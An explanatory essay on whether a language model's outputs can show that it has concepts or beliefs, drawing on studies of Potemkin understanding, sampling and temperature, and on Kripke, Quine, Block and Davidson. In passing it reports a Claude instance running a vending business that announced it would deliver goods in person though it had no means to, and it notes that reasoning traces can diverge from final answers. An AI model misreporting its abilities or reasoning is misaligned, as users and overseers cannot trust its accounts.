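# Can a Language Model's Behaviour Show That It Has a Concept or a Belief?

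## What is being asked, and what counts as a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a chatbot explains a word well, people assume that it knows what the word means, as they would with a person. That assumption is usually safe with people. Since GPT-3 made language models famous in 2020, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether anything a model outputs can show that it has a concept or believes what it states.

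An exchange with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, shows why they disagree. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked it what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing and asked it to complete the poem in ABAB. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o supplied "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

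GPT-4o may have repeated a definition it did not grasp. It may instead have grasped the definition and slipped, matching the wrong pair of lines, since the even lines of the poem end in "frost" and "lost" and "soft" sounds similar to both. Or "grasp" may be the wrong word for anything that happened. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give this combination of answers. That seems too strong a claim about a single poem, since a tired pupil might do it once, but it is more plausible about a repeated pattern, which is what they found. Across seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, they counted 94.2% of definitions as correct. Where the definition was correct, the models still failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example, and they misclassified ready-made examples in a little over a quarter of cases, where random guessing would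 be wrong half the time.

Those models are now old, but the pattern persists, though unevenly across tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story has in mind with how well they predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one test, SimpleToM, the second score was 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower than the first. The largest gap was in a Llama model, which scored 99.4% and 27.5%. On another test the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model scored higher on behaviour, the task that looks harder.

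### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. "Strawberry" may go in as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is why, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism*, a model's miscounting of the r's is more like an eyesight problem than a reasoning problem. Given a sequence of tokens, one run of the network outputs only a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). To get text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the network again. In an example from Keeling and Street's (2024) *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, a model is asked who directed *Fight Club*, and the first draw may give "David" and the next "Fincher".

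A model's answer is one sample from a distribution, and the next sample may differ. This affects how to interpret the result, because "the model said that p" may describe something the model outputs every time or only one time in fifty. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists confusing the learned distribution with a particular sample among the common errors about these systems.

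The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes it as unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and Lin warns against picturing it as a removable filter over a neutral core.

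In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. The prompt is everything the network receives as input, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched. That software can also treat some of the model's output as commands to run a search or a piece of code, then put the result into the next prompt. This lets the model work as an agent with tools. Tools can greatly improve a model's performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

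So "the behaviour of GPT-4o" is shorthand for the observed behaviour of a particular trained network under a particular prompt, sampling method and set of tools.

### Why "trained to predict" does not mean "only predicts"

According to one argument, developers train language models to predict tokens, so that is all the models do, and they therefore have no concepts or beliefs. If sound, this argument would settle the question. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what a model does, but adds that it turns out to be enough for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

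The argument is a bad one, which Millière and Buckner named the "redescription fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). In their later survey, they find two mistakes in it. It leaves out the later training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that leaving descendants is all an animal does.

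The second mistake is more important because it would be a mistake even about a base model. Predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues observe, and text written by people is full of such problems. A network might get this one right because it has seen it many times, or because it has learned something general that also works for unfamiliar names and properties. The training objective rewards both, so we can't infer from the objective which one happened.

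Anyone who says that a model "just" predicts tokens has to explain why they stop at that level, since one could equally say that it just multiplies matrices. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so we need a higher-level description to explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but cannot explain how to whisk an egg. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes the related point that humans can also be described completely at a lower level, in terms of nerve cells, and that few people think this does away with psychology.

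Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue from purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers reworked it for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company never reworked the basic formula for that use. Language models, they argue, are like Play-Doh because later training reworks them for new uses. This is right about purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the models have concepts or beliefs, since a railway timetable has the purpose of answering questions about trains and has no beliefs about them.

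This shows only that the training objective alone cannot settle whether models reason or believe. The objective is still relevant, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses it to explain why models of that time made mistakes on tasks such as forming acronyms or decoding a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. Training history can also undercut particular pieces of evidence, though each case needs its own argument. Shevlin notes that when a chatbot outputs that it feels happy, the many human sentences of that kind in its training text already explain the output, and a feeling would add nothing to the explanation.

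### What an observer can collect

Here, behavioural evidence means a model's outputs for given inputs, including the output probabilities, but not the network's internal states. There are several kinds of behavioural evidence, and they sometimes conflict.

Free answers give the most information but are the hardest to score, since someone has to decide what they mean. They include the "reasoning traces" that many recent models write before the final answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logical validity of a trace can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, so it is safer to treat a trace as more text to interpret than as a view of the thinking behind the answer.

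Forced choices (yes or no, sentence 1 or sentence 2) are easy to score, but guessing succeeds half the time. They also require the model to handle the question itself, not just the subject matter.

An observer can avoid the question altogether by reading off probabilities. Give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probability it assigns to "are" with the probability it assigns to "is". If "are" wins, the model has tracked the plural subject past a singular noun that stood in the way. For whole sentences the method adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities,

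log P(sentence) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and the model passes if the grammatical sentence of a pair scores higher than the ungrammatical one. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, set this beside a version in which the prompt asks which of two numbered sentences is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives the right number the higher probability. The two procedures look like two ways of asking one thing. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found that they can give different results, that the agreement weakened as the prompts became less direct, and that the direct measurement was on the whole the better guide to a model's linguistic knowledge. It has no human counterpart: nobody can read off a pupil the probability of every word she might have uttered.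 Its limit is that many questions, such as whether a sonnet is any good, do not reduce to a comparison between two strings.

Consistency across many samples is another kind. Keeling and Street describe how researchers use it to measure confidence. If 95 of 100 runs name David Fincher as the director, they credit the model with about 95% confidence. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, they credit it with about 40% confidence in Fincher. But the user can change the spread of answers. A setting called temperature, T, replaces each token probability p by p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the choice among the three directors falls at a single token, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, Fincher's share rises to 0.46. If the program always takes the most likely token, his share rises to 1, so the apparent confidence goes from 40%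 to 100% without any change to the network.

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers agree with each other. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its answer was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03.

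A model's behaviour also includes the actions it takes with tools, which an observer can compare with its words. Shevlin recalls an experiment in which Anthropic let an instance of its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, but it had no way to do this. By contrast, when an agent reports that a file is missing and then searches for it, its actions at least fit its words.

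### Three things an answer could reveal

"Does GPT-4o understand rhyme?" runs together questions that can have different answers.

One question is what the word "rhyme" means in the model's output. It could mean exactly what it means in English, and we would still learn little about the model from that. Some philosophers hold that a name or a word keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker, even to speakers who know almost nothing about what it refers to. Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to extend this view to language models, which get their words from human text. Other researchers, including the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, deny that training on text alone can give a model's words any meaning.

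Whether the model has the concept is a separate question from whether its words have meaning. On most accounts, having a concept requires being able to use it, for example to sort cases or support inferences. GPT-4o's use of "soft" at the end of the third line is therefore evidence against its having the concept, but not against its words having meaning.

Whether GPT-4o had a belief about the rhyme is a third question. Filling a gap in a poem doesn't assert anything, so "soft" was not a false statement about rhyme, but the "no" that followed was a true statement. Someone could hold that GPT-4o believed that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme and failed to use the belief while completing the poem, or that it had no beliefs at all, since a model can produce the right words by imitation. Researchers who try to train honest models worry about such imitation. Keeling and Street quote a warning that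 a model might report well-calibrated degrees of confidence merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

### Three senses of "establish"

Whether behaviour can establish any of this depends on how much the word demands.

In the weakest sense, behaviour establishes a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Evidence E does this for hypothesis H whenever P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not-H), and the ratio of the two determines how much the odds rise. Suppose a pupil who has the concept of an ABAB scheme will define it correctly 95% of the time, and one who lacks it 5% of the time. If an examiner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a pupil has the concept, a correct definition raises that to 95%. Now suppose a model's training text contained the definition so many times that the model would produce it 90% of the time even without the concept, and 95% of the time with it.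 The same answer then raises the examiner's estimate from 50% to only about 51%. The answer is still evidence, but very weak evidence, and a test with unfamiliar poems would provide much stronger evidence.

Behaviour might also meet a more demanding standard and justify attributing the concept or belief, as it does when people credit a pen-pal with opinions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues think it often does. In their view, ordinary practice supports attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots by default, until someone gives a specific reason not to, whereas consciousness calls for more caution. Keeling and Street are more guarded about whether models have degrees of confidence. They think it plausible but call the evidence inconclusive, and add that existing tests may fail to measure degrees of confidence even if models have them.

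In the strongest sense, behaviour would show that a model has a belief because the attribution would be true by definition. Some theories hold that believing something means behaving, or being disposed to behave, in ways that are best interpreted as believing it. If such a theory is right, there is no further fact about belief beyond how the model behaves and would behave. If belief instead requires a particular kind of inner state, behaviour can only be evidence of that state.

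Three positions recur in the debate, and they match Shevlin's three frameworks fairly well. Sceptics hold that language models have no mental states and that it is a mistake to speak as if they did. The deflationary position is that such talk is useful but not literally true, like talk about a character in a play. The affirmative position is that models can have states that deserve to be called beliefs or concepts, though these may be thinner than the human kind and present only to a degree. These labels are not standard. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues use "deflationism" for the flat denial that this report calls scepticism.

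## Why the same answers fit many interpretations

Suppose a chatbot uses an unfamiliar word, "zorp", and an observer wants to find out what it means. There are 20 objects that might be zorps. The observer asks about five of them and gets three yeses and two noes. Each of the other 15 objects could be a zorp or not, so 2^15 = 32,768 ways of sorting the 20 objects still fit every answer. The answers rule out most of the 1,048,576 original possibilities, but the next object is a zorp in exactly half of those that remain, so the five answers alone give no reason to expect a yes rather than a no.

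In practice, an observer who saw yeses for a cup, a mug and a wine glass, and noes for a hammer and a shoe, would expect a yes for a beaker. But that expectation assumes that "zorp" stands for a kind of thing people find natural to group together, and the five answers don't establish this. Three well-known arguments from twentieth-century philosophy concern how much an interpreter has to assume in this way.

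### Rules that agree so far

With 20 objects, the observer could simply ask about the other 15. Most words apply to an unlimited number of cases, and then no amount of asking finishes the job. Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about an argument he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines like this:

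x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 68 quus 57 is 5, and if quus is what she meant all along, she should have answered 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 and that her memory is perfect, but asks what makes it true that she meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* divides this into two demands. Some fact about her must settle that she meant plus and not quus, and the same fact must show why she ought to answer 125 now. Her past answers fit both functions, so they can't settle which she meant, and she never gave herself an instruction about 68 and 57. Even if she was always disposed to answer 125, that doesn't meet the demands either. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. She is also disposed to make certain mistakes, and nobody thinks she means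 a function that includes them. A disposition is also a fact about what she will answer, while the sceptic asked what she ought to answer. He considers at least ten candidates, without limiting them to outward behaviour, and concludes that there is no such fact.

If this conclusion is right, nobody means anything by any word, at least as we usually think of meaning. Doubting a test requires only the weaker point that a finite record fits unboundedly many rules, which is hard to dispute. An examiner who asks for 68 + 57 and hears 125 can rule out this version of quus, but another version differs from addition only from 1,000 onwards, and another only from a million. Arithmetic is just the clearest case. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, says that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions. Kripke's example is "tabair", which covers any table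 that is not at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is there. If a person has never talked about furniture there, her past use of "table" is consistent with her having meant tabair.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the weaker point to the evaluation of language models. A benchmark is a finite set of questions, so success on it does not establish that a model has learned the rule behind the answers. Adding questions that differ from the training data does not solve this, because the set is still finite. They also report a failure that closely resembles quus. They knew the length of the longest numbers in the models' training data and tested the models on addition. The models were nearly perfect up to that length, and their accuracy collapsed beyond it, although the rule for addition is the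 same for any number of digits. Six remedies from the literature did not prevent the collapse, though many made it start at longer numbers. The steepness of the drop matters to Barman and colleagues because a system that had learned the rule should get worse gradually as it ran short of memory or precision.

That is good evidence that those models had not learned addition, but it came from an ordinary behavioural test that included sums on which addition and its rivals give different answers. The tests that Barman and colleagues propose instead are also behavioural. In one, a model reads a school maths problem, writes down the general function behind it, and applies the function to the numbers in a second problem with the same structure. In another, it has to repeat a fixed procedure more and more times. These tests are more informative than a single accuracy score because they separate finding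 the formula from using it. They are still finite, so Kripke's argument counts against them as much as against the benchmarks, but they are preferable because they cover cases where a model relying on a shortcut is likely to go wrong.

Kripke's Wittgenstein answers the sceptic by giving up the search for a fact inside the speaker. Members of a community may say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Language models seem to meet this standard easily, because they use most words as we do. Barman and colleagues object that a community keeps correcting a speaker, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments. They also object that communal practice settles which answer is correct without revealing what ability produced it. The first objection works better against benchmarks than against chatbots, whose users correct them continually. The second is more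 serious, because the observer wanted to know about the ability.

### What complete agreement leaves open

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine described interpretations that, unlike plus and quus, give the same answers in every case.

A linguist arrives among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether he assents or dissents. She first has to work out which of his words mean yes and no. If she repeats his own remarks back and usually hears "Evet" rather than "Yok", then "Evet" probably means yes. She also has to check that the rabbit prompts his assent. A man who thinks someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence that says so, whatever is in front of him.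 So she looks for cases where he dissents, then sees something new and assents to the same question.

In this way she builds up what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the man to assent and those that would prompt him to dissent. Suppose it matches the stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for every possible stimulation.

She still doesn't know what "gavagai" refers to. It could apply to rabbits, brief stages of a rabbit's life, or attached rabbit parts. It could also name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the property of rabbithood. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, so the man assents in the same situations whichever one the word refers to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and an attached rabbit part.

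Questions about identity don't settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. The linguist could point to one rabbit at two moments and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are stages. But she has to translate "is the same as" before she can ask, and she can adjust that translation to suit either reading. If the local phrase means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a man who is talking about stages will say yes too. Quine concludes that rival translation manuals could fit everything speakers say or would say, and still contradict each other. A linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes that the man is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

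Quine does think the evidence limits interpretation. On every reading, the whole sentence "Gavagai" is right exactly when a rabbit is there. The more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker sees or hears, the less its translations can diverge. This makes a text-only model harder to interpret than the speaker who says "Gavagai", because text is the only stimulation the model receives.

An observer can do something closer to Quine's test with a system that takes images, and may find a more ordinary kind of mistake. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies the gavagai problem to an image classifier that learned the label "wolf" from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and came to attach the label to the snow. A photograph of an empty snowy field is enough to expose this error because snow can appear without a wolf, but no photograph could separate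 rabbits from rabbit stages, which always appear together.

### Conversation without thought

Quine's linguist never doubts that the man means something. Ned Block's argument, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is about a machine that talks perfectly well and has no thoughts. Block's target is a view he constructed as the most defensible version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He argues as follows:

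1. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. It then repeats the search with the conversation so far.
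4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
5. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Block supports it with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he has any talent for chess. Block does not require an intelligent creature to work the way humans do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently. He rules out only one kind of mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*,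 attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour and not to its inner processes. If that is right, behaviour might still be enough for intelligence, but it would have to include more than giving sensible replies.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair reply, but it means that the example cannot show that any real system works this way. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens.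 These numbers are tiny compared with 10^1500, so a model that copes with most of what people type to it cannot have a stored reply for each conversation.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner suggest treating the machine, which philosophers now call "Blockhead", as a null hypothesis about language models, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They think the evidence does rule it out, because models flexibly blend patterns from their training text into new text. But they accept that models sometimes reproduce long stretches of training text, and that neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of items, where there is no pattern to learn. So a model can be much more than a Blockhead and still answer a particular exam question as a Blockhead would, because the question and its answer were in the training text.

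Block partly anticipated this. He suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a fairly small store of conversations with a bag of tricks. His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. This hybrid is a better model for a sceptic about today's systems than the giant list, because it avoids the objection that the list would be too big.

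Anyone who appeals to limited memory also concedes part of Block's argument, because the number of weights in a model is a fact about its inner workings that an observer who saw only the conversation would not know. Block made the same point against people who wanted to define intelligence as sensible conversation produced without an impossibly large search. Their definition included a condition on inner processing, and he was arguing that such a condition is needed.

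### What narrows the options

A common response to all three arguments is that people are in the same position. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, make this response to another thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. They argue that if the room's behaviour gives us no reason to think it understands, similar behaviour gives us no reason to think humans do. The response is clearly right that Quine's and Kripke's arguments apply to people too. Quine applies his thesis to any speaker's language, including our own, and Kripke's example is a person, so neither argument gives us a reason to doubt models in particular.

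The same answer need not be equally good evidence about a person and a language model, because we know a lot about people besides their answers. Block points out that experiments in cognitive psychology provide overwhelming evidence against the idea that people look up stored replies. We also know that a neighbour who says "rabbit" has eyes like ours and learned the word much as we did.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) base a practical proposal on this difference in *Concept Alignment*. They argue that developers should make sure AI systems understand the world in terms of the same concepts as people before trying to give the systems human values. In their example, a young child thinks that a tall glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. An adult and this child will struggle to agree on fair shares, however much they both value fairness. Because Quine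 showed that using a language well does not guarantee shared concepts, Rane and colleagues want judgments of mutual understanding to rest on "a shared conceptual structure". They also want a higher standard of proof for AI systems than for people.

The higher standard seems right. If the linguist translates "Gavagai" as "rabbit" by assuming that the man is like her, then an interpreter who can assume less needs more evidence. It is harder to say how anyone would find the shared structure, since an observer with only behaviour to go on has the same problem as the linguist. Rane and colleagues mention comparing the arrangement of a model's internal representations with human judgments, such as whether "man" stands to "king" as "woman" stands to "queen". They accept that a match would not guarantee that the model uses these concepts as people do.

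Interpreters also rely on simplicity, and on charity, which favours readings that make the speaker accurate and reasonable. Simplicity can rule out many interpretations. If the observer puts the 20 possible zorps in order of size and considers only rules of the form "everything up to a certain size is a zorp", there are just 21 rules to choose from. If the yeses were for the smallest object, the third smallest and the sixth, and the noes were for the tenth and the fifteenth, only four of those rules fit, compared with 32,768 ways of sorting the objects without the restriction. The number is so much smaller because the observer excluded nearly all the other sortings in advance, not because the five answers are any better.

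That is reasonable only if the rules that are simple for us are also simple for the subject. The wolf classifier shows that they may not be, since snow was an easier pattern for it than the animal. But a language model learns from text by people, who have a word for rabbits and hardly ever mention rabbit stages, and this is some reason to expect it to group things as people do. Kripke rejects the appeal to simplicity altogether. He says simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. Someone who only wants to predict a model's next answer can ignore this objection, because there will certainly be a fact about whether the model outputs 125 or 5.

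### How much a pass is worth

These considerations make some interpretations more probable than others before any test takes place. Bayes' rule combines such a starting probability, called a prior, with the result of the test:

P(concept | pass) = P(pass | concept) × P(concept) / [P(pass | concept) × P(concept) + P(pass | no concept) × P(no concept)]

If two interpretations predict exactly the same answers, as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" do, no answer can change their relative probability, which depends only on the priors. Plus and quus give the same answers for sums with numbers below 57, but different answers for 68 + 57. Block's machine passes every conversational test of the length it was built for, so passing such a test is no evidence against the hypothesis that a system is a machine of this kind. The hypothesis is less plausible because of how large the machine would have to be.

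Most tests of a concept are less extreme. In the invented case of the pupil and the ABAB scheme, a pass raised the probability that the pupil had the concept from 0.5 to 0.95, because 95% of those with the concept would pass and only 5% of those without it. If 70% of those without it would pass, a pass raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.58. A failure is then stronger evidence than a pass, since it lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.14. That holds only if subjects who have the concept fail as rarely as 5% of the time.

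More questions help if the answers are independent. Ten passes in a row, at the rates of 95% and 70%, raise the probability that the subject has the concept to about 0.95. But if a subject without the concept has a 70% chance of having memorised all ten answers, and otherwise gets at least one wrong, the result changes. A subject with the concept, who still answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. A perfect score then lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.46, because a subject without the concept is more likely to get one.

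We therefore need to know how often subjects without the concept would pass. Teachers can roughly estimate this for people because they have met many pupils who had not yet learned the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on similar knowledge when they pick "keystones", sets of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. Researchers have no comparable group of language models to learn from, because people disagree about which models lack a concept. They can still lower the rate by writing questions that the training text is unlikely to contain, or questions on which a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the photograph of the empty snowy field. People who disagree about what a pass shows mostly disagree about this rate. Sceptics expect it to stay high even for questions that look new, because the training text is so large and resemblances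 to it are hard to trace. Those who credit models with concepts expect that enough varied and unfamiliar questions will bring it close to the rate for people.

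## Literal and charitable readings of an answer

Charity matters most when an answer looks wrong. In July 2024 users asked several leading chatbots whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all answered 9.11. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), the question went viral after Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI posted about it.

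As a decimal, 9.9 is larger than 9.11, because it equals 9.90. On a literal reading, the models' answer was a false claim about numbers, and if they believed it, they had a false belief about decimals. But software developers often number their releases 9.9, 9.10, 9.11, so version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. The numbers can also stand for dates, and 11 September comes after 9 September. On a charitable reading, the answer was a true claim about versions or dates.

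An interpreter has to work out what a model's words mean and what it believes together. The American philosopher Donald Davidson illustrated this with the ketch and the yawl, two kinds of two-masted sailing boat. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a yawl. He may have misjudged where the second mast stands, and so have a false belief about the boat. Or he may have seen the boat correctly but use "yawl" for what everyone else calls a ketch, in which case his belief is true. If you knew what he meant, you could work out what he believed, and vice versa, but you can't work out either from the remark alone.

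### Radical interpretation

Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker if she knew nothing about his language or opinions. He called this task radical interpretation, and the idea comes from Quine's story of the linguist and "gavagai". Davidson's interpreter starts by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances, which she can do without a translation.

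Say she notices that a man holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. She assumes that he can tell whether it is raining, and so believes that it is raining when it is. She can then tentatively conclude that the sentence is true when it is raining nearby and false when it isn't. She does the same for many other sentences, looks for words that recur, and works out what each word contributes to the truth of the sentences that contain it. She then has a theory that gives truth conditions for sentences she has never heard. When the theory implies that the man has said something absurd, she revises it or credits him with a mistake.

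The assumption that he is mostly right is the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without it. If the man might be wrong about everything, any assignment of meanings would fit what he said, provided his beliefs were strange enough. Davidson also argued that a person can be mistaken about something only if he has many true beliefs as well. A pupil who thinks 9.11 is larger than 9.9 presumably knows that both are numbers and less than 10. If she got all of that wrong too, it would be hard to say that her mistake was about decimals.

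Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, picks out three constraints that Davidson introduced at different points in his work. Coherence requires a person's beliefs to fit together, and charity requires them to come out mostly right. Triangulation is the idea that what a person's beliefs are about depends on that person, other people who can understand them, and the world they share. A chatbot that receives only text can't see anything its user sees, but they share the conversation, so the user can paste in a list of prices or software releases and ask the model to sort it.

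### What charity should maximise

Some of Davidson's early remarks sound like advice to maximise agreement between speaker and interpreter. An interpreter who followed this advice would judge readings partly by her own mistaken beliefs. A teacher who wrongly thought that 9.11 was the larger number, for example, would have a reason to interpret her pupils as thinking so too. Maximising agreement also credits speakers with knowledge they had no way of getting. Davidson later preferred to speak of the right sort of agreement instead of the greatest amount.

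Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity, in 1973. It says that an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to a speaker so that their connections to each other and to the world are as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. Sometimes this means attributing a mistake. A child who has learned that 11 is larger than 9 may conclude that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. We can see how she would reach that conclusion, so it is better to attribute a false belief to her than to suppose she means software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. The principle of humanity is probably the best of these principles for interpreting people but the least secure for models, because it relies on the speaker's mind working roughly as ours do.

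Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), argued that an interpreter should maximise knowledge instead of true belief. Imagine a man who thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. He sees a woman across the street and forms twenty detailed beliefs about "her", all of them false. By coincidence, all twenty are true of another woman, whom he has never seen or heard of. If the interpreter should maximise true beliefs, "her" refers to the stranger. That is plainly wrong, since he is thinking about the woman across the street. Maximising knowledge picks the woman he can see, because he knows a few things about her, such as where she is standing. He would know nothing about the stranger, because he would be right about her only by luck.

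This also helps interpret the answer "9.11 is larger". The answer is true of version numbers, but that is no reason to read it as a remark about versions unless something connects the model's answer with versions. 16x Eval, which makes a tool for comparing models, asked explicitly which version was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, correctly answered 9.11, but its explanation treated the version number as a decimal, an error that an interpreter who counted only true answers would have missed.

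In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop an interpreter-centred version of knowledge maximisation for AI systems. Their main example is a bank's neural network that outputs "550" for a mortgage applicant called Lucie, who wonders what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Asking what an interpreter can learn from an output is sensible when the output is a score, but it is riskier as a way of excusing mistakes. If a customer who needs the longer of two planks asks which number is larger and is told 9.11, the answer is true when the numbers are read as version numbers, but the customer still comes home with the shorter plank.

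### Four readings of the same mistake

The answer may express a false belief about decimals or a true claim about versions or dates. It may also be a slip, like those people make when they know better, or the model may have had no attitude at all towards what it said. These readings predict different answers to further questions.

| Reading of "9.11 is larger than 9.9" | Follow-up question | What the reading predicts |
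|---|---|---|
| False belief about decimals | Which plank is longer, one of 9.11 metres or one of 9.9 metres? | 9.11 metres, and the same mistake about 3.25 and 3.4 |
| True claim about versions | The same question about planks | 9.9 metres |
| True claim about dates | Which is larger, 9.45 or 9.9? | An objection that September has no 45th day |
| Slip | Write both numbers to two decimal places. Which is larger? | 9.9, and few mistakes about other pairs |
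| No attitude | The original question in a different layout | Changes of answer that no belief or aim would explain |

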